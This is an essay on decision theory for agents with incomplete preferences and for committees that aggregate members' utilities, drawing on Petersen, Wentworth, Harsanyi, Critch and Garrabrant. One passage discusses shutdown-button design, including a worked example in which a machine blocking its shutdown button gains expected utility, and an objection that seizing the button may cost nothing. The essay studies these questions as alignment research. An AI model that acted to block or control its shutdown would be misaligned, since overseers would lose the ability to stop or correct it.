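An agent that plans well might gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling, and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent can foresee its choices, including those that depend on chance. Choosing the egg over the album today doesn't commit the agent to the egg tomorrow. If it knew about tomorrow's choice, its plan already covered both days, and it could have picked a plan that takes the album tomorrow. If its path leads away from an option, it's because it picked one of several plans that were all acceptable at the time.

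Offers that the agent never imagined are harder to handle. Suppose it chooses between the album and the egg plus a dollar, and takes the album. Then someone unexpectedly offers to trade it the plain egg for the album. The agent has no preference between these, but it refuses because it could have had the egg plus a dollar. It now reliably keeps the album when offered the egg, as it would if it preferred the album.

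Petersen's results limit how far this can go when an agent's preferences are transitive and chance plays no part. If the surprise offers involve no new outcomes, no gap closes. If they do involve new outcomes, the agent still chooses freely among options it can't rank against each other, as long as no possible outcome is better than any of them. If the outcomes divide into classes, and the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two in different classes, it will always have at least as many options to choose freely among as there are classes. For example, someone who compares jobs by salary within a city, but can't compare jobs in different cities, will remain free to choose among the best-paid jobs in each city however many surprise offers come along.

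In our example there are two classes, one with A and B and the other with C alone, so the choice between B and C remains open. If we add an option D worth 3 to both members, no division into classes fits. D is better than B and at least as good for everyone as C, so the committee can compare D with both, but it still can't compare B with C. The same happens with the pizzas, where everyone accepts both toppings in place of either pepperoni or mushrooms, and with careers, if a large enough raise would settle the choice. Petersen's count therefore doesn't apply to most committees, because it requires outcomes that fall into separate classes.

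Wentworth's main objection concerns the choices that the agent does foresee. As he reads Petersen, the agent picks a plan at the outset and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. We may not know in advance which complete preferences those will be, but Wentworth replies to Petersen that this only "frontloads all the trammelling". Petersen is concerned instead with what the agent would have been willing to do. He answers that the set of plans acceptable at the start hasn't shrunk, and that the agent still wouldn't prefer a slightly improved version of one plan to all the others, which shows that its preferences are incomplete.

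### Why an efficient plan has weights

A mathematical result supports Wentworth's view of what the agent goes on to do. A plan is efficient if no other available plan is better for one member and worse for none. If the members can toss coins to decide between plans, every efficient plan maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

Write each plan as a list of expected utilities, one for each member. Since the members can mix any two plans by chance, the set of available lists is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Now take an efficient plan x*, and consider all the lists, available or not, that would give every member more than x* does. These also form a convex set, and none of them is available. Two convex sets that don't overlap can always have a straight line between them (or a flat surface, if there are more than two members). Such a line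 corresponds to weights w₁, w₂, … for which

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≤ w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

for every available x and every y that would be better for everyone. No weight can be negative, because we could then make the right-hand side as small as we liked by giving that member an enormous utility. And since y can come as close to x* as we like, the inequality also holds with x* in its place. No available plan has a higher weighted sum than x*.

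A member's weight may be zero. But if the members are mixing a finite number of plans, we can always find a positive weight for every member, and the weighted sum then respects every preference they share.

Suppose both offers in the example are certain to come. With equal weights, B scores 4, C scores 3 and A scores 2. B scores highest when member 1's weight is less than twice member 2's, and C scores highest when it is more than twice. No positive weights make A the best option. At exactly twice, with weights of 2 and 1, B and C both score 6, as does any random choice between them. So a contract under which member 1 gives way only 80% of the time, which is worth 2.2 to member 1 and 1.6 to member 2, is also efficient under those weights.

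Which options are efficient can depend on whether the members can toss coins. Suppose two members have only three options, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) to them. If they must pick one outright, all three are efficient, but no weighting of their utilities ranks (1, 1) first, because one member always has at least half the weight, and that member's favourite scores higher. If they can toss a fair coin between (3, 0) and (0, 3), each expects 1.5, so (1, 1) is no longer efficient.

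The result so far gives each plan its own weights, but it doesn't explain why a committee should use the same weights for every decision. Suppose the committee chooses first between (3, 0) and (0, 1), then between (1, 0) and (0, 3), and each member's utilities add up across the two choices. If it favours member 2 in the first choice and member 1 in the second, the members get (1, 1) in total. The opposite choices would have given them (3, 3). Each decision was efficient on its own, but the weights behind them conflict. Favouring member 2 in the first choice makes sense only if member 2 has at least three times the weight of member 1, and favouring member 1 in the second makes sense only if member 1 has at least three times the weight of member 2. Members who contract over all their decisions together will avoid such combinations and end up acting on one set of weights throughout. I think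 this is the best reason to expect contracts to produce a single utility function rather than a collection of separate deals.

### Is acting as if complete the same as being complete?

The result also applies to Petersen's agent, if we can represent its preferences by a set of utility functions and it can toss a coin. The agent rules out inefficient plans, so whichever plan it picks maximizes some weighted sum of those functions. In a comment on *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Thornley accepts a similar point about agents that have gaps in their preferences and stick to their plans. In money pumps, they act as if they had completed their preferences. We can always describe them as indifferent between all the options that nothing beats, and as preferring these to the rest.

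But such a description may fit one choice and not the next. If the agent is offered the egg, the egg plus a dollar or the album, it may take either of the last two, as if it were indifferent between them. Suppose the next choice is between the egg plus a dollar, the album and the album plus a dollar. An agent that really was indifferent would have to take the album plus a dollar, but an agent with a preference gap may still take the egg plus a dollar.

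Thornley also questions whether an agent that reliably keeps the album when offered the egg minus a dollar wants the album more in any other sense. For instance, the agent may be unwilling to pay to raise its chance of getting the album instead of the egg minus a dollar, whereas someone with a genuine preference would normally pay at least a little.

Wentworth's description seems right for a single plan that covers everything the agent foresees. Once the agent has settled on that plan, anyone who deals with the agent faces, in effect, one utility function. The preferences alone don't determine which one, because two agents with the same gaps in their preferences can settle on different weights. Even an outsider who knew their preferences perfectly couldn't predict what each one would hold out for.

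This dispute matters to its participants because it bears on how to design a machine with a shutdown button. The designers want the machine to do useful work without using resources to cause or prevent a press of the button. A preference gap between outcomes with a press and outcomes without one seems to achieve this. Under Wentworth's matched agreement, however, the machine would cause a press in some cases and prevent one in equally many others. The overall chance of a press would stay the same, but the designers would no longer decide in which cases it happens.

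Thornley replies that resisting shutdown means giving up some utility. In his example, a machine that leaves the button alone gets 1 unit of utility in its first period and has a 0.1 probability of reaching a second, where it gets 2 more. If it blocks the button, it gets nothing in the first period but has a 0.9 probability of reaching the second and getting the 2 units there. Blocking has the higher expected total, 1.8 against 1.2. But it is worse for any given length of life, yielding 0 instead of 1 if the machine stops after the first period and 2 instead of 3 if it reaches the second. Thornley would train the machine to prefer whichever option is better for each length of life, and argues that filling gaps in its preferences can't overturn a preference it already has. Another commenter objects that taking control of the button might not require giving up any utility, or might require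 it only after the first moment at which a shutdown could occur.

Thornley's more recent paper, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), starts with agents that have preferences only between lives of the same length. Together with other conditions, this implies that they fill the gaps in their preferences by maximising expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. If this works, how an agent's gaps get filled matters more than whether they get filled.

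### What stands in the way of a contract

Members who would all gain from a contract may still fail to make one. The most basic obstacle is enforcement. When the committee reaches C, member 1 has 3 and would have to accept 2 to keep the promise. If nothing binds member 1 to it, member 2 expects member 1 to veto that step and so refuses the first swap, and the committee stays at A.

Repetition can give member 1 a reason to keep the promise. Suppose the same two offers come every month, each time starting from A, and B always follows C. Member 1 gets 2 a month if they keep the promise. If they break it, they get 3 once and then 1 a month, because member 2 never trusts them again. If each month counts for a fixed fraction of the one before it, keeping the promise is at least as good for member 1 as breaking it when that fraction is at least one half. People in a firm or a household can also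 rely on courts or on their reputations. A single agent has to rely on its own resolve, and Gustafsson argues against treating resolve as a rational way to avoid money pumps. Thornley finds the objections to resolve less serious when predicting how an agent will behave than when judging how it ought to behave.

Members may also disagree about what will happen. If member 1 puts the chance of the second offer at 0.8 and member 2 puts it at 0.3, the contract is worth only 0.6 to member 2, who refuses. Members could therefore agree about the value of every option and still not sign. If the forecasts are swapped, member 1 expects 2.7 and member 2 expects 1.6, so both sign, though at least one of them is mistaken. Members who disagree like this might want a contract whose weights shift as evidence comes in, and a fixed utility function wouldn't describe their behavior under it.

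Private information can prevent a deal even when the forecasts agree. Suppose both offers are certain, and the members have to settle the probability r with which member 1 will give way. Member 1 gets 3 − r and so wants r to be low. If C is worth 0 to member 2, member 2 will accept only if r is at least 1/2. If C is worth −2, r must be at least 3/4. Only member 2 knows which is true, and member 2 has an incentive to claim −2 either way. Suppose member 1 makes a single final offer. Offering 3/4 guarantees member 1 a payoff of 2.25. Offering 1/2 gives 2.5 if member 2 accepts and 1 if not, which is better on average if member 1 is more than 5/6 sure that C is worth 0. In that case member 1 will offer 1/2, and if C is actually worth −2, member 2 will refuse and they will miss a deal that would have benefited both.

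A different procedure, for example a standing rule that r is always 3/4, would solve this particular case, but Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure works in general. They considered a seller and a buyer who each know only what an item is worth to themselves, where the ranges of possible values overlap and neither value gives any clue to the other. No voluntary procedure that runs without an outside subsidy ensures that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more. The seller has a reason to exaggerate the item's value to get a better price, and the buyer has a reason to understate it. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best procedure leads to a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. It captures about 84% of the gains that would be possible if each knew the other's value.

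This obstacle is probably smaller inside a single mind than inside a firm, since the parts of one mind may hide less information from each other. But we can't assume this, because the theorem depends on what each party knows, even when the parties share a body.

Finally, working out the terms takes thought. In a comment on Thornley's post, David Johnston points out that closing some gaps could take a hundred times as much thought as leaving them open, while closing them all arbitrarily may produce preferences that aren't transitive. A committee that contracts over one pair at a time could easily end up with such preferences. Three members who each want a different topping might settle on pepperoni over mushrooms, then mushrooms over olives, then olives over pepperoni, with a different member giving way each time. A trader could then drain money from the committee, which was safe from this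 while it still had its gaps.

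## What if the members hold different beliefs?

Members who contract over all their decisions together end up with one set of weights, but only if they agree on the odds. John Harsanyi proved the standard result for this case in 1955. Suppose that the members and the committee itself all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the committee finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does. (Economists call a requirement like this a Pareto condition.) Then the committee's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions:

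u₀(x) = θ₁u₁(x) + θ₂u₂(x) + … + γ,

where no weight θ is negative and the constant γ makes no difference to any choice.

An example shows why the function has to be a sum. Suppose option a gives two members utilities of 2 and 0, option b gives them 0 and 2, and option c gives them 1 each. Each member expects 1 from a fair coin toss between a and b, so both are indifferent between the toss and c. The committee must then be indifferent too, which puts u₀(c) halfway between u₀(a) and u₀(b). The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, and only a weighted sum satisfies all the resulting conditions. The committee therefore can't favour c for treating the members equally.

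### Gaps at either level

Harsanyi's theorem assumes Completeness for both the members and the committee. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, drop this assumption and describe each member, and the committee, by a set of utility functions. They prove that every function in the committee's set is still a weighted sum of one function from each member's set, though the weights may differ between functions in the committee's set. The proof needs a technical condition, which holds, for example, if finitely many functions describe each member.

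A committee can therefore have complete preferences even if its members don't, provided it settles on one utility function from each member and one set of weights. If it leaves the weights open, its preferences can have gaps even when every member's preferences are complete. The veto rule is the extreme case, in which the committee makes a swap only if no possible weighting counts against it.

A partial agreement about weights reduces the number of unranked pairs but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose the members of the pizza committee, who each get 2 from their favourite topping and 1 from the other, have agreed only that the pepperoni member should have between 46% and 54% of the weight. Pepperoni and mushrooms remain unranked, because each scores higher under some of these weights. But mushrooms with extra cheese scores higher than pepperoni under all of them, so the committee would now swap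 pepperoni for it, which the veto committee refused to do.

Danan finds a limit to this when a single procedure has to work for every possible committee. Suppose the procedure ranks two options only by how the members value those two, and each member's utility functions put x anywhere from 1 above y to 1 below it. Nothing then distinguishes x from y, so a committee with complete preferences must call them equal. If the members become more decided, some of their functions drop out, but given the other conditions, Independence implies that the committee must still call x and y equal. The same argument applies to any two options, so the committee would be indifferent between everything. Danan avoids this result with procedures that give up either Completeness or Independence. One accepts a change only if it is an improvement under every weighting in a set, and another ranks options by their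 worst score across such a set.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

So far the members have agreed on the odds of every lottery. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks what happens when they disagree about the odds. Critch considers two parties who could share one machine, such as a couple with a household robot or two nations with a powerful AI system. If sharing is unattractive, they may build rival machines. Here, the parties are the members, and the machine carries out the committee's rule.

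In Critch's example, which also appears in Critch and Russell (2017), *Servant of Many Masters*, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that it will be red and a 10% chance that it will be green, and Bob believes the reverse. They could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

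A robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can't match this:

| Rule | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has less than 1/3 of the weight | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Alice has between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Alice has more than 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Bet on the colour | Gives the cake to whoever was right | 27 | 27 |

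At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 there is a tie, which the robot could break by looking at the colour. But then one of the two never gets more than half the cake and so expects at most 20.

### How the weights move

Critch's general model gives each member i a utility function Uᵢ over whole courses of events and a set of beliefs Pᵢ about how the world responds to the committee's actions and what the committee will observe. The committee follows a policy, which specifies an action for every history h of past observations and actions. Call a policy efficient if no other policy looks better to every member, judged by that member's own beliefs. Critch proves that a policy is efficient if and only if, for some starting weights w₁, w₂, … that are not negative and add up to 1, it always picks an action a that maximises

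w₁P₁(h)E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂P₂(h)E₂[U₂ | h, a] + …

Here Pᵢ(h) is the probability that member i assigned in advance to the observations in h, assuming the committee took the actions in h. Eᵢ[Uᵢ | h, a] is the utility member i now expects if the committee takes action a and follows its policy afterwards.

As shown earlier, an efficient plan maximises some weighted sum, here w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] + …, where each expectation uses that member's own probabilities. Each expectation is an average over possible histories, so the sum splits into one part for each history. The part for history h contains the probabilities Pᵢ(h). What the committee does after h affects only that part, so it does best by maximising each part separately, which gives the formula.

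If the members share the same beliefs, Pᵢ(h) is the same for all of them, so it cancels and leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights. Otherwise, each member's effective weight is wᵢPᵢ(h), so members who predicted the observations better gain weight relative to the others.

Suppose two members start with equal weights, and the committee observes something to which the first gave a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The ratio of their weights becomes 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9:1. A second such observation multiplies the ratio by nine, to 81:1. The committee will now give up anything worth less than 81 to the second member to gain something worth 1 to the first. If the second observation had favoured the second member by the same margin, the weights would be equal again.

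Both members can accept this in advance because each expects its own weight to increase. The first member expects that after one observation it will hold 90% of the weight with probability 0.9 and 10% with probability 0.1, for an average of 82%. The second member expects the same average for itself. They can't both be right, but they can sign without first resolving their disagreement.

How much they bet depends on how much they disagree. If Alice gave red a probability of only 0.6 and Bob gave it 0.4, a red cake would move the weights to 3:2, and the robot would still split it. Both would prefer this, because betting the whole cake would be worth only 18 to each. Now suppose the robot sees two coloured lights before it divides the cake, and Alice and Bob disagree about each light in the same way. If both lights are red, the weights move to 9:4 and the robot gives Alice the whole cake. Each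 of them expects 20.4, slightly more than from an even split.

The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. As Critch notes, a policy that serves one member and ignores the other is also efficient, though the other would be unlikely to agree to it. The members still have to bargain over the weights, and what each could get without a deal affects how they bargain.

### After the bet

Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and would now prefer to split it. His tastes haven't changed, and he may still think the bet was a good one. Alice has no reason to release him, since she would give up 10 units of utility. Like the contract for two swaps, the bet therefore has to bind the members. If the loser could veto the final division and hold out for half, each would expect 20 units instead of 27. Critch and Russell say that such contracts depend on the members' willingness to honour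 them after the bets have been settled.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) illustrates the problem with a simulated agent on a grid. The first member wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that its moves always succeed. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ground is slippery, so that each move has a 20% chance of taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The researchers computed a policy from the theorem and ran it in both kinds of world.

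In the world where moves always succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. The first member had given this run of successes a probability of 1 and the second 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the ratio of their weights had shifted by a factor of about six in the first member's favour. In the slippery world, the first move went wrong. The first member had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

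The researchers also estimated how much reward the losing member expected at each point on the path, by running 100 simulations from that point under the member's own beliefs. In the first world, the second member expected a good outcome until the agent turned, when its expected reward fell sharply. In the slippery world, the first member stopped expecting a good outcome after one move. The researchers suggest that a losing member may be tempted to stop cooperating at such moments.

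The experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because the agent followed a policy computed from the theorem and no member in the simulation could quit. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, raised further concerns in their published reviews. One asked for more experiments, including some in which the agent can't see its full situation. Another pointed out that the agent plans from models it already has, whereas reinforcement learning means learning from rewards. A third concern was that people may prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

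The method doesn't remove the incentive to misreport beliefs, although one reviewer thought it did because a member whose model predicts badly loses weight. In the cake example, suppose Bob reports honestly, but Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely. A red cake then moves the weights to 5:1, and she still gets all of it. A green cake moves them only to 5:9, and at those weights the robot splits the cake. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27, while Bob's expectation falls to 18. Critch lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem, and the members would need to solve it before they could rely on the formula.

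Members may also have different beliefs because they have seen different things. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, and then put it back. Each sees only their own ball. If both draw white, each thinks the other probably drew black, so the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. But anyone who hears both opinions, including the two themselves, can work out that both balls were white, which makes the number even. Critch's theorem assumes that the members have already learned each other's beliefs, updated on them, and still disagree. Members who haven't done so may do better to share information before they bet.

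### Should a committee act on a bet?

Mongin objects to giving weight to agreements that rest on conflicting beliefs. In his example, a poor country with old traditions could get a free bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbour. Some citizens want the old way of life to disappear and think the bridge will end it. The rest want to preserve it and think the bridge will bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin calls this spurious unanimity because their reasons contradict each other. He argues that an outside body deciding whether to build the bridge should not treat the citizens' agreement as a reason to build it.

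*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker example. Two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. If each is 85% sure he will win, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel and prefers to fight. But each prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, so if they agreed on the odds, at most one of them would want to fight.

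The cake bet fails a similar test. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) require, besides unanimity, that some shared belief would make the trade attractive to everyone. Under any shared belief about the chance of red, Alice's and Bob's expected utilities from the bet add up to 30, so at least one of them gets 15 or less, compared with 20 from an even split. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) propose testing whether an allocation is efficient under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. If we add up Alice's and Bob's utilities, the bet fails this test too, because it lowers the total from 40 to 30 whichever colour appears.

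An impossibility theorem, which Mongin summarises, underlies this dispute. Suppose the members disagree about both probabilities and utilities, and the committee must have a single probability distribution and a single utility function. If it must also respect every strict preference the members share, it has to copy one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. Under a stronger Pareto condition, no such committee is possible. Critch's committee avoids the theorem because it doesn't have a single probability distribution. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler instead require the committee to respect unanimity only about options whose odds everyone agrees on. They prove that the committee's utility function and probability distribution are then each a weighted sum of the members'. With equal weights, such a committee would think red and green equally likely and split the cake, which Alice and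 Bob would each consider a loss of 7.

One reply to the objection is that it concerns what an outside judge should conclude, while Alice and Bob are making a deal for themselves. Mongin separates these questions, and Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say they are arguing only against society using the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not against the duel itself. So the objection doesn't undermine Critch's theorem as an account of what members would agree to. It has more force against someone who designs a committee for the members and wants it to serve them well given the true odds.

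Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, argue that even an outside judge will find it hard to forbid such bets consistently. In their example, Ann and Bill have safe incomes and want to bet on the oil price, because Ann thinks a high price is likely and Bill thinks a low one is. Cai and Djal have risky incomes that depend on the oil price in opposite ways. Cai shares Ann's beliefs, and Djal shares Bill's. A regulator who wants to stop bets should still allow Ann to insure Cai, since they agree on the odds, and Bill to insure Djal for the same reason. It would be odd to forbid these two trades just because they happen side by side. But together they leave all four people with what they would have if Ann bet with Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. If the regulator's verdict on Ann and Bill shouldn't change when Cai and Djal leave, the regulator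 has to allow the bet. Crès and Tvede prove that a regulator who accepts these three principles must allow every trade that all its parties want.

The last principle is the easiest to reject. In the original pair of trades, Ann took on risk from someone who needed to shed it. Once Cai and Djal leave, nobody has that need, and the remaining trade is a bet. A regulator who cares why people trade has a reason to treat the two situations differently. Crès and Tvede also report a more basic objection by the economist Darrell Duffie, who sees no good reason to respect people's tastes but not their beliefs, since both are part of their preferences.

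Spurious agreement can arise even when members have the same beliefs, if those beliefs are imprecise. In an example from Kurata and Nakamura (2025), *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, two politicians, Ann and Bob, consider a reform. It gives Ann 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other, and gives Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. Both regard any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 as plausible for Ann's good state, and they judge one policy at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high at every plausible probability. Neither judges the status quo at least as good as the reform, because each expects 10 from the reform at the probability most favourable to them. Yet their utilities from the reform add up to −40 in either state.

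Suppose the committee must refuse to endorse an option whenever all its members refuse. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if the members' tastes are sufficiently varied, the committee must then base its tastes on a single member, or only on members who all hold the same precise belief. The ordinary Pareto condition, which applies only when all members endorse an option, is less demanding. Kurata and Nakamura note that it allows every member to have some weight as long as at least one probability distribution is plausible to all of them.

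### What an outsider would see

Critch's committee has no gaps in its preferences once members with complete preferences and precise beliefs have set their starting weights, because every available action then has a score after any history. In a single decision, the committee looks to an outsider like any other that uses the weighted-sum rule. But no fixed weighting of the members' utilities fits its choices over time, because the weights depend on what the committee has seen.

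Such a committee can look inconsistent, because it may pay to trade a prize away and then pay to get it back, but it never accepts a sure loss in doing so. Suppose it holds a prize worth 10 to Alice and nothing to Bob. Before the cake arrives, an outsider offers to exchange the prize, for a small fee, for one worth 15 to Bob and nothing to Alice. The weights are equal, so the committee pays. If the cake turns out to be red, the weights become 9:1, and the committee pays another fee to get the first prize back. It then has the prize it started with and has lost two fees. If the cake turns out to be green, the committee keeps Bob's prize. It knew that either could happen when it paid the first fee.

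The committee seems to treat a red cake as evidence that Alice's wishes matter more, which is strange because the colour has nothing to do with the value of either prize. Critch compares this to a belief in objective moral truth. The formula is the same as Bayes' rule for an agent who thinks one member is right about both how the world works and what is worth pursuing, and who uses observations to find out which member it is. Critch suggests that a mind built this way might experience the shift in its priorities as discovering the answer to a moral question.

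An outsider may not be able to tell from the committee's choices that its members disagree about facts. Suppose Alice and Bob both thought red and green equally likely, but Alice got 54 from a whole red cake and 6 from a whole green one, while Bob's values were the reverse. Suppose also that each got two thirds as much from half a cake as from a whole one of the same color. A committee that gave them fixed, equal weights would then make the same choices about the cake as the one that settles their bet. Duffie also points out that different beliefs can look just like tastes that vary with circumstances.

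The committee's past therefore matters even when it doesn't affect what can happen next. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, argues that this is appropriate for groups, though we usually tell individuals to ignore the past. A group's later judgements can respect its earlier ones only if past events count. The members' current weights are a hidden state, much like the distribution of wealth in Wentworth's market.

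Markets follow a version of the same rule. Gajdos and Tallon recall that an allocation of goods across uncertain states is efficient exactly when it maximises a sum of each person's weight times their own probability times their utility. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that, in an efficient allocation, whether a consumer survives in the market over the long run depends only on their patience and beliefs, whatever their attitude to risk.

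The same can happen inside a committee. Suppose Alice and Bob each repeat their own prediction for every cake, and nine of the first ten turn out to be red. The ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is then 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to one. If Bob can learn from the cakes, his predictions will improve and the ratio will stop growing, but he won't recover the weight he has lost. An outsider who arrives after the tenth cake is in effect bargaining with Alice alone.

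## What changes if the committee maximises a product instead of a sum?

A robot that maximises a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities may split a cake between them, but only because each values half a cake at more than half of a whole one. If they valued cake in proportion to its size, the robot would give all of it to whoever had more weight, so raising Alice's weight from 49% to 51% would take her from no cake to all of it. With equal weights, the robot would have no reason to prefer an even split to any other.

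In the essay series *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) examines what happens when we multiply instead of adding. The name refers to a family of methods that maximise a geometric expectation, including Nash bargaining.

### From averages to products

Suppose a quantity X takes the positive values x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … An ordinary expectation multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the results. The geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

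G[X] = exp(E[log X]) = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × …

A fair coin toss between 1 and 4 has an ordinary expectation of 2.5 and a geometric expectation of √(1 × 4) = 2. If either value is 0, the geometric expectation is also 0, however high the other is.

To apply this to a committee, imagine that you don't know which member you will turn out to be, and that wᵢ is your probability of being member i. Each member's view of a plan is an ordinary expected utility, E[uᵢ]. The geometric expectation over members is then

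(E[u₁])^w₁ × (E[u₂])^w₂ × …

This is the product rule. If we measure each utility from the disagreement point, it is also the weighted Nash bargaining solution. For two members with equal weights, the formula gives the square root of Nash's product, so the same plan maximises both.

When members divide a fixed amount of something, and each values its share in proportion to the share's size, maximising the product gives each member a share equal to its weight. If two members have shares x₁ and x₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, moving a small amount from the second to the first changes the logarithm of the product at a rate of w₁/x₁ − w₂/x₂. This rate is zero at the best split, so the shares are in the same ratio as the weights, and a member with 51% of the weight gets 51% of the total.

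The same calculation links bargaining to a rule for gamblers called Kelly betting. Suppose you have $100 and can bet at even odds on a coin that you think has a 60% chance of landing heads. Betting everything on heads maximises your expected wealth, but gives you a 40% chance of losing it all. A Kelly bettor maximises the geometric expectation of wealth, which is (100 + b)^0.6 × (100 − b)^0.4 for a bet of $b on heads. This is highest when b is 20. Garrabrant interprets the bet as a bargain between two possible future selves. The one who will see heads owns $60 and bets it on heads, and the one who will see tails owns $40 and bets it on tails. The two bets cancel out except for $20 on heads.

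*Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* applies this to Critch's theorem, where members gain or lose weight according to how well they predict. Suppose a second bettor with $100 gives heads only a 10% chance and so bets $80 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the two bettors have $120 and $20. This 6:1 ratio matches the ratio of the probabilities they gave to heads, and Critch's formula would shift their weights by the same factor.

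Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among actions with uncertain payoffs, also fits this pattern. It picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. A gambler who thinks three slot machines have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being the best will pull them in those proportions. If he always pulled the likeliest one, he might never discover that another machine is better. Suppose each machine has a committee member who only wants that machine pulled, and whose weight is the probability that it is the best. The product rule then divides the pulls in proportion to the members' weights, as it did with the cake.

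### Weights, zero points and scales

Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, asks what a committee has to know about its members before it can combine their utilities. To maximise the sum, it needs a weight and a scale for each member's utility. To make the worst-off member as well off as possible, it needs a scale and a zero point for each. Under either rule, a badly chosen scale gives one member nearly everything. The sum favours a Cookie Monster who gets vast utility from each cookie, and the worst-off rule favours an Oscar the Grouch whose utility barely rises above zero whatever happens. The product rule needs weights and zero points but, as with the pizzas, no scales.

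Garrabrant also shows that some choice of scales makes all three methods agree. We can choose the scales so that every member gets exactly 1 from the plan with the highest product. Near 1, a small change in a number almost equals the change in its logarithm. So if another plan had a higher weighted sum, mixing in a little of it would raise the weighted sum of the logarithms, and therefore the product. But the product is already as high as it can be, so no other plan has a higher weighted sum. The plan also does best for the worst-off member, since a plan that gave everyone more than 1 would have a higher sum.

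*The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves formal versions of the claim that Nash's solution, which maximises the product, leans towards maximising the sum rather than equalising utilities. For example, suppose two members divide a pound, and the first gets a utility of √x from a share of x while the second gets 2√(1 − x). The sum is highest when the first member's share is 0.2, and the utilities are equal when it is 0.8. The product is highest at 0.5, halfway between those shares. That split achieves 95% of the highest possible sum, but gives the worse-off member only 79% of the utility they would get if utilities were equal.

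In the members' original units, the product rule's choice maximises a weighted sum in which member i has the weight

wᵢ / (uᵢ − zᵢ),

where uᵢ is the utility that the member expects from the chosen plan, and zᵢ is its zero point. A member who is doing well therefore counts for less when the committee considers a small change. These weights depend on which plans are available, whereas the weighted-sum rule fixes them in advance. An outsider who saw only one decision couldn't tell the two rules apart, because we could always find fixed weights that explain it.

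### Preferring a coin toss

Suppose two equally weighted members must choose between an option worth (1, 0) to them and one worth (0, 1). Each option has a product of 0. A fair coin toss gives each member an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25, so the committee prefers the toss to either of its possible outcomes. A weighted-sum committee never does this, because the sum for a toss always lies between the sums for its two outcomes.

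Garrabrant's rule averages each member's utility over chance before multiplying across members. If the committee instead multiplied the members' utilities in each outcome first, it would get 0 for heads and 0 for tails, so the toss would have an average value of 0.

This preference breaks Independence. Call the options A and B, and the toss between them M. The committee prefers M to A. Independence requires that preference to hold when M and A are each mixed equally with B, so the committee should prefer an even gamble between M and B to an even gamble between A and B. But the gamble between M and B gives the members 0.25 and 0.75, for a product of 0.1875, while the gamble between A and B is M, with a higher product of 0.25.

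The other three axioms still hold, so the committee has no preferential gaps. It can also respect unanimous preferences without using a fixed weighted sum. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the committee itself satisfies Independence. (Kelly betting doesn't break the axiom by itself, since it amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth.)

Garrabrant defends the violation with the example of a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which would be much better for him and about as good as Boston for her. Here is one set of utilities that fits the story, with equal weights:

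| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Boston | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| California if there's an offer, otherwise Boston | 3 | 10.4 | 31.2 |
| California if there's an offer, otherwise Atlanta | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |

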